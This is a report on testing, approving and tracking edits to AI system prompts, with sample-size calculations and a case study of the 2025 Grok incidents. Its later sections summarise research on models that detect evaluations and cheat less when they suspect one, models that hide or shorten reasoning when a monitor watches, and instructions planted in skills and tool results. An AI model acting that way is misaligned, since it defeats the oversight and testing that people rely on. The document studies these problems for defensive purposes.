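*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example of ablation. A model had to work out how long a team of workers would take to finish a puzzle. The researchers divided the prompt into three parts, removed each in turn, ran the model five times without it, and compared the answers with the usual answer of 1.

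| Part removed | Five answers | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 5 |
| The requirement to convert the units of the answer | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5 of 5 |
| The instruction to report a smaller number than the one calculated | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 5 |

An instruction with no measurable effect today can have one after somebody edits a different line of the prompt. The instruction to report a smaller number appeared to do nothing while the conversion was in place, and an engineer might have left it in the prompt as harmless. After the researchers removed the conversion, the model followed the instruction in one run of five, answering 30 instead of 60 (middle row).

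The first row also shows that an unchanged answer does not mean the model produced it in the same way. The model had neither the size of the puzzle nor the speeds, so it had nothing to calculate from, yet it gave its usual answer four times out of five.

Two lines can also hide each other's effects. If the cleaning company's prompt contains both "Be brief" and "Keep every reply under 40 words", the poison centre's number might appear in 99% of replies with neither line and in 90% with either or both. An engineer who removes one line at a time would still see 90% and conclude that neither does any harm. Removing both would raise the figure to 99%.

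*Beyond Recall* gave a model a long description of a person, then removed the single sentence that seemed most relevant to a question. It found no clear effect in 16 cases chosen because the full description had made a large difference. The paper suggests that other sentences reinforced the same pattern, and proposes removing related sentences in groups.

Claude Code's prompt may have contained overlapping instructions to be brief. Anthropic says the length limit caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not name. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found such instructions in the prompt after Anthropic withdrew the limit. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", do not come from the withdrawn line, so Anthropic may have removed one request for brevity and left others in place.

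A 30-line prompt has more than a billion possible subsets of lines, too many to test, but only 30 ways to remove one line and 435 ways to remove two. We infer from these examples that a workable compromise is to test the prompt with each line removed on its own, then with all the lines on the same subject removed together. If the company adds three lines at once, it can test all eight combinations of those three.

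### Each model separately

*Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how safely six models used tools under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged the use of tools. Depending on the prompt, the Claude model behaved safely in 74% to 95% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 16% to 73%. An edit to the prompt that lowers one model's rate of safe behavior by 21 percentage points could therefore lower another's by 57, so a company that changes its supplier cannot reuse its old test results for the new model.

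Testing an added instruction on one model may not show how it affects another, even when both come from the same company. Anthropic designed its length limit to shorten Opus 4.7's answers. A test on that model alone would have given no information about the limit's effect on Opus 4.6, whose answers were already shorter.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A company planning such a test has to choose how small a loss it wants to detect and how often it is willing to miss one. The usual convention allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of the chosen size. If the old prompt passes 80% of questions and the new one 77%, and each version gets its own random sample, each needs

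*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900 questions.

The 7.85 is approximately the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the conventional two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power.

Sending the same questions to both versions is more efficient. Only the questions on which the versions disagree carry any information about which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. If *D* is the share of questions on which they disagree and *L* is the loss to be detected, the number needed is roughly

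*n* ≈ 7.85 × *D* / *L*².

If the old and new versions get different results on 10% of questions and the new version scores three points lower overall, detecting the loss takes about 870 questions. The new version would do worse on about 57 of them and better on about 30. If the edit made no difference, each of those 87 results would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split as uneven as 57 to 30 would be unlikely.

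| Share of questions on which the versions disagree | Shared questions needed to detect a loss of 3 points | Shared questions needed to detect a loss of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 870 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 15,700 |

Disagreement ranged from 6% to 35% in Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, so no single row is right for every edit. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two methods on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Using the same questions for both models typically reduced the number needed by a factor of 2.15. The reduction would be larger if two prompts on one model agree more often than two models do, which may well be the case.

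If the company tests both versions on the same 200 questions and their results differ on 10% of them, it would detect a three-point loss only about 27% of the time. It would therefore most likely find no regression, whether or not the added instruction caused a loss of that size.

The company also needs more test questions if it wants positive evidence that little has changed, as Lee and colleagues' stricter rule requires. If the largest acceptable decline is one percentage point, the two versions give different results on 10% of questions, and the added instruction does no harm, the company needs about 7,800 questions given to both versions for an 80% chance of showing that any decline is within the limit.

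These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the 500 poisoning reports are 50 incidents, each described in ten ways, they contain less information than 500 separate incidents. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the margin of error on one reading test about three times as wide, which is like having a ninth of the questions. Kotawala also warns that three of five common software methods for calculating sample sizes give about half the correct number when a user adjusts their output for shared questions in the way that seems natural.

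Running many tests increases the risk of false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless edit, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant loss. Anthropic's 3% drop is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared in two models, but outsiders cannot calculate how unlikely that is without knowing the number of tasks. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test, but that also makes real losses easier to miss. For a safety claim, it would be better to repeat any test that shows a loss, using new questions, since delaying a word limit by a day does little harm.

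Researchers have begun looking for ways to run the most relevant tests first when a full set is too expensive to repeat. *CASPER* (2026) tried one such method on two revisions of a coding agent's prompt.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The cleaning company's 500 test replies about poisoning contained no failures, but the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. In general, after *n* independent trials without a failure, rates of up to about 3/*n* remain plausible at the 95% level. To show that the assistant recommends a dangerous mixture in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if exactly one fails.

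Common safety tests can be too small to catch rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. StrongREJECT, a widely used test, has only 313 prompts, so a model that produces something harmful once in 1,000 prompts on average has a 73% chance of passing it without a failure.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how many people use the assistant. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million conversations a month would produce about 100 failures.

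The researchers ran 90 prompts 100 times each, generating 9,000 responses per model. Repeating prompts is a good way to find those that fail only occasionally, but the 9,000 responses are not independent trials. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Google's Gemma answered 14% of the time when it should have refused, but its answers were not always harmful. One of OpenAI's open models produced gibberish in 6% of its responses.

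Published results of 0% can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared results reported by leading AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. A "0%" reported without the number of trials may also have been rounded down. Customers who deliberately attack an assistant are even harder to cover in testing, because they do not choose their questions at random.

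Comparing two small rates takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one. If an added instruction doubled the rate of dangerous advice from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the company would need about 235,000 separate conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Few companies would run that many conversations to test an instruction that sets a word limit.

Some researchers are trying to get the same information with less testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how a small test can miss failures even when its questions resemble real ones, because customers ask so many more. It presents a way to forecast these failures from far fewer queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes another way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs. The company would have to repeat either estimate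 for the new prompt.

### Long conversations

Testing missed the Claude Code bug partly because the bug appeared only when someone returned to an old session. Tests that check only the first reply also miss any effect of an instruction that depends on what has already happened in the conversation.

In *History Anchors* (2026), researchers gave models 100 scenarios in which an AI agent had already taken three harmful steps, and asked them to choose the next action. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When the researchers added one sentence asking the model to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, the same models chose an unsafe action between 91% and 98% of the time.

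A line like that looks harmless, and the cleaning company might well add "Stay consistent with what you have already told the customer" to stop the assistant from contradicting itself. The line would have no effect in a test of first replies, because the assistant has not said anything yet. In a real conversation where the assistant had already given bad advice about bleach, the line might make it repeat that advice. Under the neutral prompt, the assistant made no unsafe choices in 100 scenarios. This would normally put the failure rate below about 3%, but that limit applied only to the prompt without the added sentence.

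Without the added sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose unsafely 76% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48% of the time. The sentence could therefore raise Gemini's rate by at most 24 points. A company that measured only the increase would wrongly rank Gemini as the safer model.

To test longer conversations, the company could give the model old transcripts under the new prompt and have it write the next reply. This takes little compute, but the earlier replies in each transcript come from the old prompt, so the conversation is not one the new version would have produced. Having a second model play the customer from the first message avoids this problem, though the simulated customer may behave differently from real ones. Using both methods would at least reveal problems that one of them misses.

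### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would with a customer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article.

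In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during the company's behavioural tests and scored each transcript for test awareness. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

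*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect of adding a line telling the model that its environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The task offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

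If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, a comparison of two prompts will understate the difference between them. In an extreme case, a new line might raise the failure rate in real use from 10% to 30%, while the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and never fails when it does. The failure rate in testing would then rise only from 0.4% to 1.2%. The company could detect the real increase with about 60 conversations per version, but would need about 1,900 per version to detect the increase in testing. With the 500 poisoning reports, it would probably find no statistically significant difference.

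Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion helps less than it used to. AISI found that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then have less to check, even if the agents' actions stayed the same.

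The cleaning company can make its tests harder to recognise by using the full assembled prompt from the live website and messages with real customers' spelling mistakes and digressions. It can also use peralice's method of running part of the test twice, once with a line stating that the conversation is a test and once without. If the assistant gives the poison centre's number more often with that line, its behaviour depends on whether it detects a test, and the company should not rely on the pass rate. If nothing changes, testing may not affect the assistant's behaviour, or the assistant may have detected this test without the line.

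## Approval, version records and rollback

Suppose the marketing staff reword the cleaning company's word limit to exempt the poison centre's number, and the new version passes its tests. Someone still has to decide whether to release it, and the company has to make sure that customers get the text it tested. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, failed at one of these steps three times in 2025.

### Who approves the edit

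Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, sets out four conditions for moving an AI system from testing into use:

- The program that goes live is the one the company tested.
- So are the model version, the instructions, the tools and the settings that ought to stay the same.
- The test results came from that combination and not from an earlier one.
- Someone entitled to approve the change approved this version, and did so in the right order relative to the evidence.

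Under the last condition, an approver who decides before the tests has to confirm the decision once the results are in.

Azarang leaves open who should approve a change. The marketing staff are a poor choice to approve the word limit because they asked for it. The safety engineer who traced the limit's effects could approve it. The pharmacy's renewal tool would also need approval from a pharmacist and from whoever controls access to the prescription records. We infer this from ordinary change control. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, want a prompt's records to include each version, the reason for each change, the settings in which the prompt ran and the people involved in approving it.

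Software can make some of the routine decisions. In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee propose a check for model updates that compares the old and new versions on a fixed set of safety questions. It returns "release", "block" or "escalate", with a short card recording the counts. They worried about updates that raise the overall safety score but bring back failures an earlier version had suppressed. A prompt edit can do that too, and a company could run the same comparison on two prompts. The approver would then mainly handle the escalated cases.

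### Recording what the model reads

Somebody can change the text behind a name such as "prompt 12" without changing the name. A content hash is safer because a program calculates this short code from the text itself, so altering even a comma produces a different code. Azarang describes one system whose records listed the wrong release name twelve times in a row, although every hash in them was correct.

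Azarang also read the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI models. By default, none records a single hash covering the model version, instructions, tool descriptions and settings. Of the 27 that serve models or agents, 16 give each combination a version number. Each numbered version stays fixed, but a movable pointer determines which one is live.

An assistant's assembled prompt also changes between conversations, because software fills in the customer's messages and often the date. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), changing only the date in the system prompt, among plausible dates from 2024 to 2026, switched an average of 1.5% of one model's outcomes and 7.1% of another's. These averages count only questions that the model answered on both dates, and some of the switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

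A hash of the whole assembled prompt would therefore be different every time. Azarang proposes deciding in advance which parts must stay the same between testing and use and which are supposed to vary. The cleaning company could hash the fixed parts and log the values its software inserts. The log would contain customers' messages, some about poisonings, so the company would also have to decide how long to keep it and who may read it.

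The hash also allows a stronger control, though this is our own suggestion and we have not found it in use for prompts. Just before the text goes to the model, software could hash the fixed parts and compare the result with the list of approved versions. If the hash is not on the list, the software would use the last approved prompt instead. The check has to run after every program that can add text, because anything added later would reach the model unchecked.

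### A small share of users first

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a release platform for guardrails, the filters that block attacks on a model. Nobody can alter a version once it is on the platform. Several versions run side by side, and a router sends each customer's requests to one of them. To roll back, the operator points the router at the old version, which is still running. A company could route each conversation to one of two prompts in the same way.

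The platform also allows shadow deployment, in which the new version receives copies of real requests but nobody sees its output. The cleaning company's new prompt could answer every real poisoning report for a month while customers got the old prompt's answers. Only the first reply in each conversation would be realistic, since the customer's next message responds to the old prompt's answer. To try this with its renewal tool, the pharmacy would have to disconnect the shadow copy from the prescription records, or customers would get their tablets twice.

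After that, a small share of customers gets the new version. Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 replies an hour, and a new line makes one reply in 1,000 hateful. If everyone gets the line at once, the assistant writes 10 hateful replies an hour, or 160 in sixteen hours. If 1% of conversations get it, the assistant writes one every ten hours, or between one and two in sixteen hours. Staff may wait longer to see the first example at 1%, but the fault does far less damage before they act.

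The cleaning company receives only two poisoning reports a month, so a two-week trial on 5% of its customers would almost certainly include none. Evidence about rare events like poisoning therefore has to come from the tests before release.

The company should also assign each customer, rather than each message, to one version of the prompt. Otherwise a single conversation could mix replies from both versions, and nobody would know which one caused a problem.

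### What triggers withdrawal

Failures in ordinary software are often obvious. But the blog tianpan.co (2026) points out that the usual signals for a rollback, such as error messages and slow responses, don't detect a change in what a language model writes. The servers look healthy, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint two weeks later. The blog is about new models, but these signals miss the effects of a prompt edit in the same way.

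*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of change between two versions. Sort each response into a type, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to a person, and let *g*(*x*) be the type that a version chooses for request *x*. The drift is then

*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)],

the share of requests for which the type changes. If 15 of 500 requests go from declining to answering, *D* is 3%. *RADE* treats a change as a reason to look at those requests, not as a failure, because the new version may be the better one.

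*D* would miss the harm that worries the cleaning company. It counts a reply as an answer whether or not it includes the poison centre's phone number, so the phone number could disappear from every reply while *D* stayed at zero. *RADE* recommends scoring the content separately for this reason. The company would need at least one trigger for each safety claim. For example, it could withdraw the edit if even one first reply to a poisoning report omits the phone number.

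It should choose these triggers before release, when nobody yet has a stake in explaining the results away. We would also make it easier to authorise a withdrawal than a release. The person on duty at night could be allowed to restore the last approved version without asking anyone, but not to write a new prompt. If no approved version is safe, that person should be able to switch the assistant off and replace it with a page showing the poison centre's number.

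### Three failures at Grok

Grok answers questions in its own app and also replies publicly to posts on the social network X when a user tags it.

In February 2025, X users found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk, who owns xAI, had not been involved, and that "the system is working as it should". The open prompt did let users find the line, but change control was not working as it should, since one employee acting alone could add an instruction to the public version of Grok.

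In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began giving people replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that some of them had asked about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that Grok uses on X, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. This time there was a review process for prompt changes, and xAI said that somebody had circumvented it. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not say who had done this, how, or exactly what they had changed. Grok's replies to users blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's replies are not evidence of how its prompt was changed.

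The third failure began at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, according to xAI. An update to code that runs before Grok's replies on X added old instructions that xAI had meant to stop using, although nobody had edited the prompt. They stayed in place for 16 hours, while Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 PM on 8 July.

| | February | May | July |
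|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | One line of the system prompt | The prompt for replies on X | Code that added old instructions to the prompt |
| What failed, according to xAI | An employee did not ask for confirmation | Somebody circumvented the review | A code update had an effect nobody intended |
| How it came to light | Users read the prompt | Users saw odd replies | Users and xAI's staff saw hateful replies |
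| How xAI ended it | Removed the line | Reversed the change | Switched Grok off on X, then deleted the instructions |

The February and May changes violate Azarang's condition about approval. The July case violates the condition about instructions, because the model was reading text that was not part of the approved prompt. Requiring a second person to approve every prompt edit would have covered the February and May changes but not the July case.

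### The three lines xAI blamed

*Groks instructies*, a Dutch website's copy of xAI's statement, lists eleven added instructions. Most are harmless, such as replying in the language of the post or leaving out links. xAI removed instructions in a series of ablations and identified three as the main culprits:

- Grok speaks bluntly and doesn't mind offending people who are "politically correct".
- Grok should pick up the "tone, context and language" of a post and match them in its reply.
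- Grok should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already contains.

xAI reported that these lines made Grok set aside its core values in some circumstances so as to be engaging, and reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. It traced one effect to the second line alone: Grok gave more weight to fitting in with the earlier posts than to answering responsibly or refusing.

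That is plausible, because one sentence asking for consistency with earlier behaviour had a similar effect in the *History Anchors* experiments. The line about tone would also look harmless in a test that sent Grok a single polite question.

But outsiders cannot check xAI's conclusion. The company gave no figures for its ablations and did not say whether it had removed the lines singly or together, which matters when several of them push the same way. Other facts fit the explanation imperfectly:

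- According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Echoing earlier posts does not explain those well.
- On 9 July Musk had given a looser explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".
- Musk had announced a significantly improved Grok on 4 July. *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that posts attacking Democrats and Hollywood's Jewish executives followed "in short order", whereas xAI dated the cause to the night of 7 July.
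- xAI also took a permission to be politically incorrect out of the prompt for the Grok 3 model after the antisemitic posts, though the newer Grok 4 had one in its own prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports.

None of this refutes xAI's account. The old instructions may have worsened a tendency that other lines or the model's training had already produced.

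### What xAI had promised in May

After the May incident xAI made three promises, and July tested each of them within eight weeks.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find the line about offending politically correct people in the published history. Its absence is consistent with xAI's explanation that code had added the line, but it also means that nobody outside the company could have caught the line by reading the published prompts. Willison called xAI's manual publishing inadequate and wanted the repository to update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That may not be enough, because the repository consists mostly of templates, files with gaps that other software fills in, and a later program can still add text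 that the template lacks.

xAI's second promise was to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It may have kept the literal terms of that promise, since the July change was to code. Its July statement described extensive tests for each new model, including tests of the model together with Grok's prompt and tools, but did not say whether the code update had gone through them. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked which checks xAI had introduced after May and whether it had followed a different process for the 4 July update.

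xAI also promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to whatever its automated systems missed. The update went live at 11 PM, and xAI first mentions seeing bad responses "on the morning of July 8". Even if its staff noticed only at noon, Grok went on posting for another three hours. That evening Grok's account credited "the millions of users on X" with helping xAI to identify the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Either the night team did not see the posts, or it saw them and could not or did not stop them. The two call for different remedies, and xAI did not say which it was.

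Afterwards xAI deleted the instructions, re-ran simulations of the threads that had triggered Grok's failures, and announced more monitoring and more steps before release. Replaying the threads was a sensible re-check because it used the conversations in which the old version had failed.

Deleting the instructions did not remove what Grok had already posted. Later that month, xAI found that when someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and returned the "MechaHitler" meme, and that when someone asked what it thought, it searched for Musk's opinions. xAI changed the prompt again, and this time Willison could cite the public record of the edit and the added line, in which xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

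Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, mentions that Grok has also generated naked images of X users without their consent, though a prompt edit may not have been the cause. In August 2026, International Business Times UK (2026) reported that users had used a loophole involving their X profile bios to get Grok to post offensive messages. Reviewers at xAI would not have seen those bios when checking a proposed change.

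### Matching a test result to the system in use

xAI's July tests, whatever they were, described a version of Grok that nobody on X was using. Customers of other companies generally cannot tell whether they are in the same position. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. It looked for a chain of custody, a term from criminal evidence for the unbroken record of who held an item. Here the chain would connect a published safety test to the system that answers a customer, and it has three links:

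1. The safety report names the exact version that the developer tested.
2. The live system tells its user which version is answering.
3. The provider explains which changes in behaviour lead it to test again, or to limit what it had claimed from the earlier tests.

None of the 13 documented all three. The third link matters most for a prompt edit, because the model's name and version can stay the same while its instructions change.

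The paper also reports four small probes of systems in use. The first examined responses that steer the user away from a risky request without refusing it, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. The second compared services running the same model, DeepSeek V3, and the third compared languages within a single service. The fourth repeated requests over 30 days, with the randomness in the model's word choice set as low as possible. Behaviour varied in each probe.

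The probes cannot show why responses differ. If two services that both offer DeepSeek V3 respond differently, one may have added a system prompt, installed a filter or compressed the weights to save money. Responses can also differ between languages without any such change, because the same weights and prompt can produce different behavior in French. The probes therefore do not prove that any provider secretly altered anything, and four probes give little evidence of how common such variation is.

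*The name is not the model* gives an example of the same difficulty. A model reached through one route cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule in about one in ten of its refusals. The researchers had checked the system prompt, and it contained no such rule. The model never cited the rule when reached through another route. Either the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of software had inserted it, and the caller could not tell which.

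A second audit, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), reached much the same result. It scored nine developers and seven hosts and found none that let an outsider verify that the live system was the one described in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not match its names to those versions. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an interface for programmers disclosed which dated version the chatbot ran. Anthropic came closest to identifying the version it had tested, though some of its figures are the highest from several internal versions.

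Both audits cover only what companies publish, so a developer with excellent internal records may still fail. Keeping verifiable version records is technically feasible. The host Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old ones available, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to a system prompt, filter or tool within a fixed time, and reserve full re-evaluation for changes that shift capabilities or refusals beyond a threshold.

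A company that rents its model can watch for changes itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap method that repeatedly requests a single token of output, records the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens, and tests whether their average has changed. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports finding several undisclosed changes with this kind of monitoring. It works only where the provider reveals some of these probabilities, and an alarm doesn't show what changed or whether it matters for safety. An alarm would give the cleaning company a reason to send the 500 poisoning reports again.

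### What a published prompt tells outsiders

Publishing system prompts is still unusual. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading systems, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic left out the descriptions of its model's tools. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) found that most developers keep their prompts confidential, and some instruct the model not to reveal them. It also found that some of the developers who publish their prompts began after public pressure, as xAI did in May.

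Neumann and colleagues argue that even a complete, honest prompt would be weak evidence of safety, because it records what the developer wants and the model may do something else. The same words can also have different effects in different models or in a longer conversation. If a regulator approved systems by reading their prompts, a company could pass with well-written instructions that its model ignores, or write reassuring instructions and train the model to behave otherwise. They therefore want regulators to judge the system's behaviour in its actual setting, and developers to repeat tests after each prompt update.

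The July instructions support them. One of the eleven told Grok to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". A reviewer checking the text for a commitment to neutrality would have found one, a few lines away from the instructions xAI blamed for the hate speech.

Researchers disagree about how far a prompt controls a model. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) collected the claims made in 287 papers dating from 2022 to 2025. Some authors wrote that developers can "instantly govern model behaviour" by editing a prompt, while others wrote that people who write prompts are "essentially operating blind". Neumann, Sargeant and Singh did not test which claims were right, and newer models may follow instructions more reliably.

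Publication does let outsiders notice an edit and ask about it. Users found the February line by reading it. On 8 July 2025, while the old instructions were still live, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* on a different change, an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Because xAI had published the history of its instructions, Willison could search it for a line that xAI blamed and report that the line was missing.

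Outsiders have to test a system to find out what an edit does, but developers' terms of use can restrict that testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score of the nine for public disclosure, prohibits using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes".

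## Instructions added after deployment without a release

The eleven old instructions reached Grok by mistake in July 2025, but most platforms are designed to let text that the developer has never approved reach the model every day. Customers write their own system prompts, users ask an assistant to remember things, and agents (assistants that use tools to work through a task in many steps) write notes for their own later use. The weights stay fixed, so this is not continual learning, but the model's behaviour can still drift from what the developer tested.

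### Six routes into the context

| Route | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Who can see it | Review before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's system prompt | The company that builds on the model | Until that company edits it | That company, and usually not its users | The company's own, if it has one |
| Saved memory | The assistant, from what a user tells it | In ChatGPT, until the user deletes it | The user, though perhaps not in full | None, unless the user checks it |
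| Skill file | Anyone, often a stranger | Until someone removes or replaces the file | Anyone who opens the file | Depends on the source; some public collections require none |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | Until the supplier changes it | The platform and the supplier; users rarely look | Automated checks in ChatGPT's public directory; private connections skip them |
| Retrieved document | Whoever wrote the page, email or file | Usually one conversation, unless software fetches it again | Anyone with access to the original | Normally none |
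| Agent's own notes | The model | Until the agent or the customer deletes them | The customer | None, unless the customer asks for one |

A customer's prompt is the most orderly kind of instruction added after deployment without a release. According to the third-party guide *Claude Managed Agents*, a customer of Anthropic's hosted service defines an agent's model, system prompt, tools and skills once and reuses them under an ID. One edit to that definition can therefore affect every later session.

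Saved memory is harder to track. OpenAI keeps a saved memory even after the user deletes the chat it came from. ChatGPT also draws details from past chats, and these change without anyone editing them. If a user switches this feature off, OpenAI schedules the details for deletion within 30 days. According to a reply to chiemi_baba in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, the summary users see does not necessarily include every memory.

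A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. Li et al. (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, explain that the only required file is SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. A user installs a skill by copying the folder, and the skill then works with whatever access the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a count of 238,180 different skills by March 2026, and an earlier study of 31,132 skills in which about one in twenty showed signs of malicious intent. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that some community collections list skills without a mandatory security review. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), the official validator checks the syntax of the file's header. This check does not show what the instructions will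 make an agent do.

OpenAI used to lock an app's tool descriptions once the app was public, and the supplier had to resubmit the app to change one, according to a rule quoted in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. Under the current procedure, described in OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI periodically fetches each supplier's tool definitions and compares them with the published ones. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. If the supplier has deleted a tool, OpenAI removes it as soon as a scan detects the deletion.

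OpenAI stores only the tool's definition, not the program behind it. The supplier can therefore change what the tool returns without any review, as long as the result still fits the definition. Retrieved documents can enter the context this way, along with any instructions planted in them.

### A system that edits its own instructions

Some developers let a model rewrite its instructions in order to improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, built a system of this kind called ACE. It keeps a "playbook", a list of short items that each record a strategy, a fact about the subject or a common mistake. Every item has an identifier and counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. One cycle has four steps:

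1. The model attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks the items that helped or misled it.
2. The same model, in a second role, studies the attempt and its outcome and draws lessons.
3. In a third role, it turns those lessons into a few new or corrected items.
4. Ordinary software merges the items into the playbook. It also removes near-duplicates, either after each edit or when the playbook gets too long.

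The edits are small because complete rewrites can make the model perform much worse. With an earlier method, the notes in one run had grown to 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and the model was scoring 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and its score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. Small numbered edits also suit change control because a person can see what changed and delete a single item.

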